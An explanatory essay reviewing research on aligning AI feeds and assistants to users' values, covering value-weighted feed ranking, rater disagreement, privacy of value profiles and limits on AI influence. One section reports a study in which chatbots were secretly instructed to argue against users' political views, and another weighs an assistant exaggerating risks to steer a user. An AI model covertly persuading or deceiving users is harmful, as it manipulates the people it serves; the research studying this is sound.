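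Flourishing takes years to observe, so developers would need measures that give results sooner. The paper suggests measuring changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness, and checking whether an AI that helps with a task leaves the user better able to do it alone. The second measure seems safer, because a lonely person may feel more connected after every conversation with a chatbot while seeing less of her friends. In the DeepMind trial, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed. Those who used it without a profile, or with summaries of past conversations, also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. The group with survey profiles did not show the same decline, and the researchers suggest this may be because its chatbot seemed more machine-like.

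*Positive Alignment* contains no experiment, and it leaves open when an AI may resist what a user says she wants. Its emphasis on consent also brings the target back towards preferences, since the user chooses which idea of flourishing counts. That choice resembles Sen's ranking of rankings and has the same weakness, because a person might authorise an assistant to push her towards a goal she holds only out of shame.

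Consent given in advance works well for Dana. On a Sunday afternoon, rested and annoyed about the week before, she could tell her assistant to interrupt her at midnight and ask whether she wants to stop. The interruption would be unwelcome, but she would have asked for it and could still dismiss it. Someone who never turns this feature on would get no help from it, even if she needed it more than Dana does. As a fallback, a developer could have the assistant ask every user after half an hour whether they want to stop.

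## Ranking and answering by a user's own values

A feed could use a model of Dana's values to choose what she sees as well as when to interrupt her. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a system that reorders a person's feed on X (formerly Twitter) according to which of Schwartz's values they want to see more or less of.

### From sliders to a ranking

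GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and rates how strongly it expresses each of the 19 values, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). The user has a slider for each value, which runs from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The system multiplies each slider's weight by the post's label for that value and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × label 1) + (weight 2 × label 2) + … + (weight 19 × label 19)

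Posts with the highest scores come first, and tied posts stay in the platform's order.

Suppose Dana sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5, power to −1 and novelty to −0.5, and leaves the other sliders at 0. The table shows how three real posts from the paper score under her settings. The researchers labelled the first post as an example for GPT-4o to follow, and GPT-4o labelled the other two.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Novelty | Dana's score |
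|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new White House initiative on women's health research | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A tour of Tesla's new computing cluster | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
| How the author became a vice-president at Amazon | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 |

If Dana moves the power slider back to 0, the Amazon post rises to 2 and overtakes the Tesla post. She can see why, which she couldn't with a hidden vector.

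GPT-4o gives the label 0 both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that attack it. For someone who cares about nature, a post mocking conservationists therefore counts the same as a football result. The score also puts all of a person's values on one scale, which would hide a preferential gap like Nadia's. Hiding such a gap matters less when ranking posts than in a decision about emigrating.

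### What users noticed

In the first of two experiments, 141 Americans filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's feed and ranked them by one of that person's most important values. Participants saw the top 20 posts next to the top 20 in the platform's order, without labels, and had to say which feed had more content reflecting the value. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 90% for caring but 47% for interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting other people).

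In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings. Those who moved one slider succeeded 73% of the time, and those who moved more than one succeeded 62%.

Neither experiment asked people which feed they preferred. Someone can recognise a feed full of posts about tradition and still find it dull. The sessions were also too short to show whether anyone would keep using such a feed or benefit from it.

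The slider settings are indirect evidence of what people want. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between a person's settings and questionnaire scores was 0.39. Participants had filled in the questionnaire just before, which may have encouraged them to choose settings that matched their answers. Even so, many settings differed from the person's values, sometimes for good reasons. In separate interviews, one woman who valued nature turned the nature slider down because she expected X to show her the worst of the debate about it.

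The order of posts in the resulting feeds was almost unrelated to the platform's order, with a rank correlation of 0.06, about what random shuffling would give. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone can't support this, since sorting the posts alphabetically would probably give a similar figure.

The analysis of the content is more informative. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in the engagement-based feeds. Users' own settings raised the prominence of values concerned with other people's welfare about three and a half times as much as they raised that of values such as power and achievement.

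A post that expresses a value may not help the reader live by it. Dana could turn achievement up to 1 and spend two hours reading about other people's promotions instead of doing her coursework. Ranking only changes the order of posts, so it can't be used to suggest that she put the phone down.

### People disagree about what a post expresses

The ranking also assumes that a post expresses the same values to everyone. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts for all 19 values, after training and a short test. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it strongly expresses concern for all people and doesn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility, which some saw in the reminder not to judge by appearances.

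The researchers measured agreement by comparing how two people ranked the 19 values in the same post. The table shows the average rank correlation between one person's ratings and various alternatives.

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
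| The trained GPT-4o, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

These figures understate how much people agree. If two people each see one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly below zero, although they agree that 17 other values are absent. When someone finds no values in a post, the correlation can't be calculated, so the researchers had to leave out those cases, even when both people found none. Comparisons between rows are therefore more meaningful than the numbers themselves.

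Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used GPT-4o without special training and reported that its labels were closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's were. This is compatible with the table, because a label can be close to the average without being close to anyone's rating. Suppose three people rate a post 0 for caring and three rate it 6. A label of 3 matches the average but is three points off for all six people. Dana's feed would then give the post a middling position whether she would rate it 0 or 6.

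Some of the disagreement is systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and power, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If so, a system needs to know Dana's values both to set the weights and to work out what each post means to her.

To address this, the researchers asked each person 25 questions about posts that had divided earlier raters and used the answers to adjust the labels. This raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, a much smaller gain than from training GPT-4o on posts with broad agreement. They tested the method on new posts but not on new people.

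Disagreement about single posts may matter less for a whole feed. Caring was one of the two most disputed values in the ratings, yet people recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time. A feed that shows only 20 of 270 posts can be filled with clear examples, leaving out the borderline cases. When a user sets several sliders at once, few posts are clear examples of everything she asked for, which may partly explain why people recognised those feeds less often.

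### Using the profile to persuade

A company that knows which values guide Dana's choices also knows which arguments might persuade her. It could sell her the same phone as a tool for her coursework or as a way to keep in touch with friends.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot, which participants could personalise with a summary from the AI they normally used. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when a conversation offered a natural opening.

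Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from no effect. In a comparison group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's view moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation would have shifted about 21.

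The covert campaign failed largely for lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of people in this group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This is reassuring about chatbots but much less so about feeds, because a feed can show content on a subject its user hasn't raised.

The experiment didn't compare tailored arguments with general ones, so it can't show how much a value profile would add. Other evidence on this is mixed:

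- Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, cite a 2025 experiment with 900 people by Salvi and colleagues. GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it, which would turn an even chance into 64%. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information.
- In their own experiment, Dalmiere and colleagues had GPT-4 write political texts tailored to each reader's profile. These changed people's minds no more than neutral texts did.
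- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive and better prompts up to 27%, and both mattered more than personalisation.
- *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more money for charity than general ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both.

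A profile therefore seems to help a persuader a little, and an inaccurate one can make them less persuasive. But most of these experiments used demographic facts or general personal information, and an accurate account of someone's values could be more useful.

A platform can also influence people without any such profile, so banning value profiles would not prevent this kind of influence. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the feed slightly shifted the emotions people expressed in their own posts.

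### Storing intimate data

A person's values can reveal their religion, their politics and what they feel guilty about. PRISM-X participants were wary of AI that uses their psychological characteristics.

Preference data also reveal much of this. Sorensen and colleagues' grouping method largely separated liberals from conservatives, and Yun and colleagues' model inferred people's values from ordinary chats. Dana's viewing history probably reveals more private information than 19 slider settings do.

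A value profile does add one risk. Because it is short, readable and useful in many situations, an insurer, an employer or an abusive partner who gets hold of it could use it, just as an assistant can. Someone who stole Dana's viewing history would first have to analyse it, though a language model makes that easy.

A platform could partly protect Dana's profile by ranking posts on her phone. The labels describe posts, not users, so the platform could send everyone the same labels, and her phone could multiply them by her weights, which would never have to leave the device. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that individual users could run their method themselves, and their own version collected posts through a browser extension. An assistant that runs on a company's servers can't protect a profile this way, because the model needs the profile as input.

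### When the person changes

A feed based on the values Dana held in January may keep her from discovering other values, and a feed based on past values would suit a newly arrived refugee even less.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes five limits on how an AI may influence what people want:

- The AI shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against her longer-term commitments.
- She should still endorse the outcome when she looks back on it.
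- The AI shouldn't change her too much or too quickly.
- It shouldn't make her factual errors worse.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third limit has a precise form. At each point in time, developers would compare what the person wants under the AI with what she would have wanted under some baseline, such as no AI at all. Each gap has to stay below a maximum, and the gaps together have to stay within a budget B:

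gap in month 1 + gap in month 2 + … ≤ B

Suppose that, left alone, Dana would become interested in her family's religion, and the importance of tradition to her, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three months. Her feed follows her January profile, shows her nothing about religion and keeps her at 0. The monthly gaps between where she is and where she would have been add up to 1.2. The total would also be 1.2 if she would otherwise have stayed at 0 and the feed had persuaded her to become religious at the same pace. Both feeds would exceed a budget of 1, so the rule covers keeping a person's values from changing as well as changing them.

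Nobody can observe what Dana would have become without the feed. A platform could estimate the average effect by giving different feeds to randomly chosen groups, but not the effect on her. The choice of baseline is also a value judgement. The paper, which reports no experiments, suggests that the right comparison for an educational AI might be a human tutor. It concedes that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone already heading towards addiction.

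Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest simpler safeguards, such as letting users change their sliders at any time or press a button to mark a post that fits their values. Dana's midnight clicks on that button, though, would be no more reliable than midnight clicks elsewhere.

Learning from preferences can also trap people. One interviewee complained that her ordinary feed depended on her reactions to earlier posts and that she couldn't change it. A slider would let her try something else immediately.

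### When the values are harmful

Some people hold values that an AI shouldn't help them act on. *Position*, the June 2026 workshop paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations, collects survey evidence that such values are common. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe is never justifiable.

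Some of the paper's evidence is not about values. For example, it reports that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but people can believe this and still hate that it is true.

The paper proposes a fixed minimum standard for every AI, whatever its users want. The AI should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's real problem, without ever giving up accuracy, honesty or respect for the law. Beyond that, it can match the user's language and customs, and follow her values where reasonable people differ. If someone who puts family first asks about care for an elderly parent, advice that ignores her loyalty to her family is bad advice. But if she asks how to bribe an official to get her father a hospital bed, the AI should refuse, however common bribery is where she lives.

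Honesty also limits how an AI may serve a person's own values. Dana cares a lot about her coursework, and an assistant could use that to get her to go to bed by exaggerating the risk that she will fail. The paper rules out such exaggeration even if it works.

The floor excludes less than the paper's examples suggest. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so respect for the law doesn't prevent an assistant from advising on it. Accuracy requires the assistant to mention the evidence of harm, but a parent can accept that evidence and still put obedience first. The paper also says that no external standard settles questions about gender roles, so by its own test many sexist views would seem to count as legitimate differences. Excluding them would require a further principle, such as a rule against helping one person harm another.

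The values a feed can rank by depend on how users can express them. Schwartz's list has no slider for cruelty, and the worst setting may be −1 for tolerance, which pushes down posts that welcome people who are different. A value profile written in free text could include cruelty or anything else.

### Limits and control

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a proposal by Kirk and colleagues for "personalisation within bounds", in which people can adapt an AI to their liking as long as it follows rules that their community shares. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest how this might work in a feed. The platform would measure how prominent each value is in everyone's feeds and keep each user's feed within a range of that distribution. If tolerance scores between 1 and 6 in most people's feeds, a user who sets the tolerance slider to −1 would still see enough tolerant posts to bring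 their feed's score up to 1.

A limit of this kind restrains people with unusual settings but not a harmful majority. If most users turned tolerance down, the permitted range would shift down too. A fixed floor wouldn't move, but someone has to decide what it contains, and many users may disagree. A platform could use both, with a floor to prohibit some things in every feed and a range to keep people from shutting out everything unfamiliar.

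Shared limits are just as necessary for systems that learn from preferences. A reward model trained on the preferences of the PRISM participant who distrusted vaccines could learn to avoid accurate answers, and a reviewer could not see this by reading the model. In a written profile, the reviewer could find "distrusts vaccines" and decide how the AI should handle it.

Giving users control of their profiles helps most with errors and with values that have changed. It does little to stop a company from using the profile to sell advertising. Preventing that would take a law or a design that keeps the profile on the user's device. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect that platforms, if they adopt the method at all, will combine value scores with predicted engagement, because engagement is profitable. Dana would then control 19 weights, and the platform would set a twentieth for how likely each post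 is to keep her watching.
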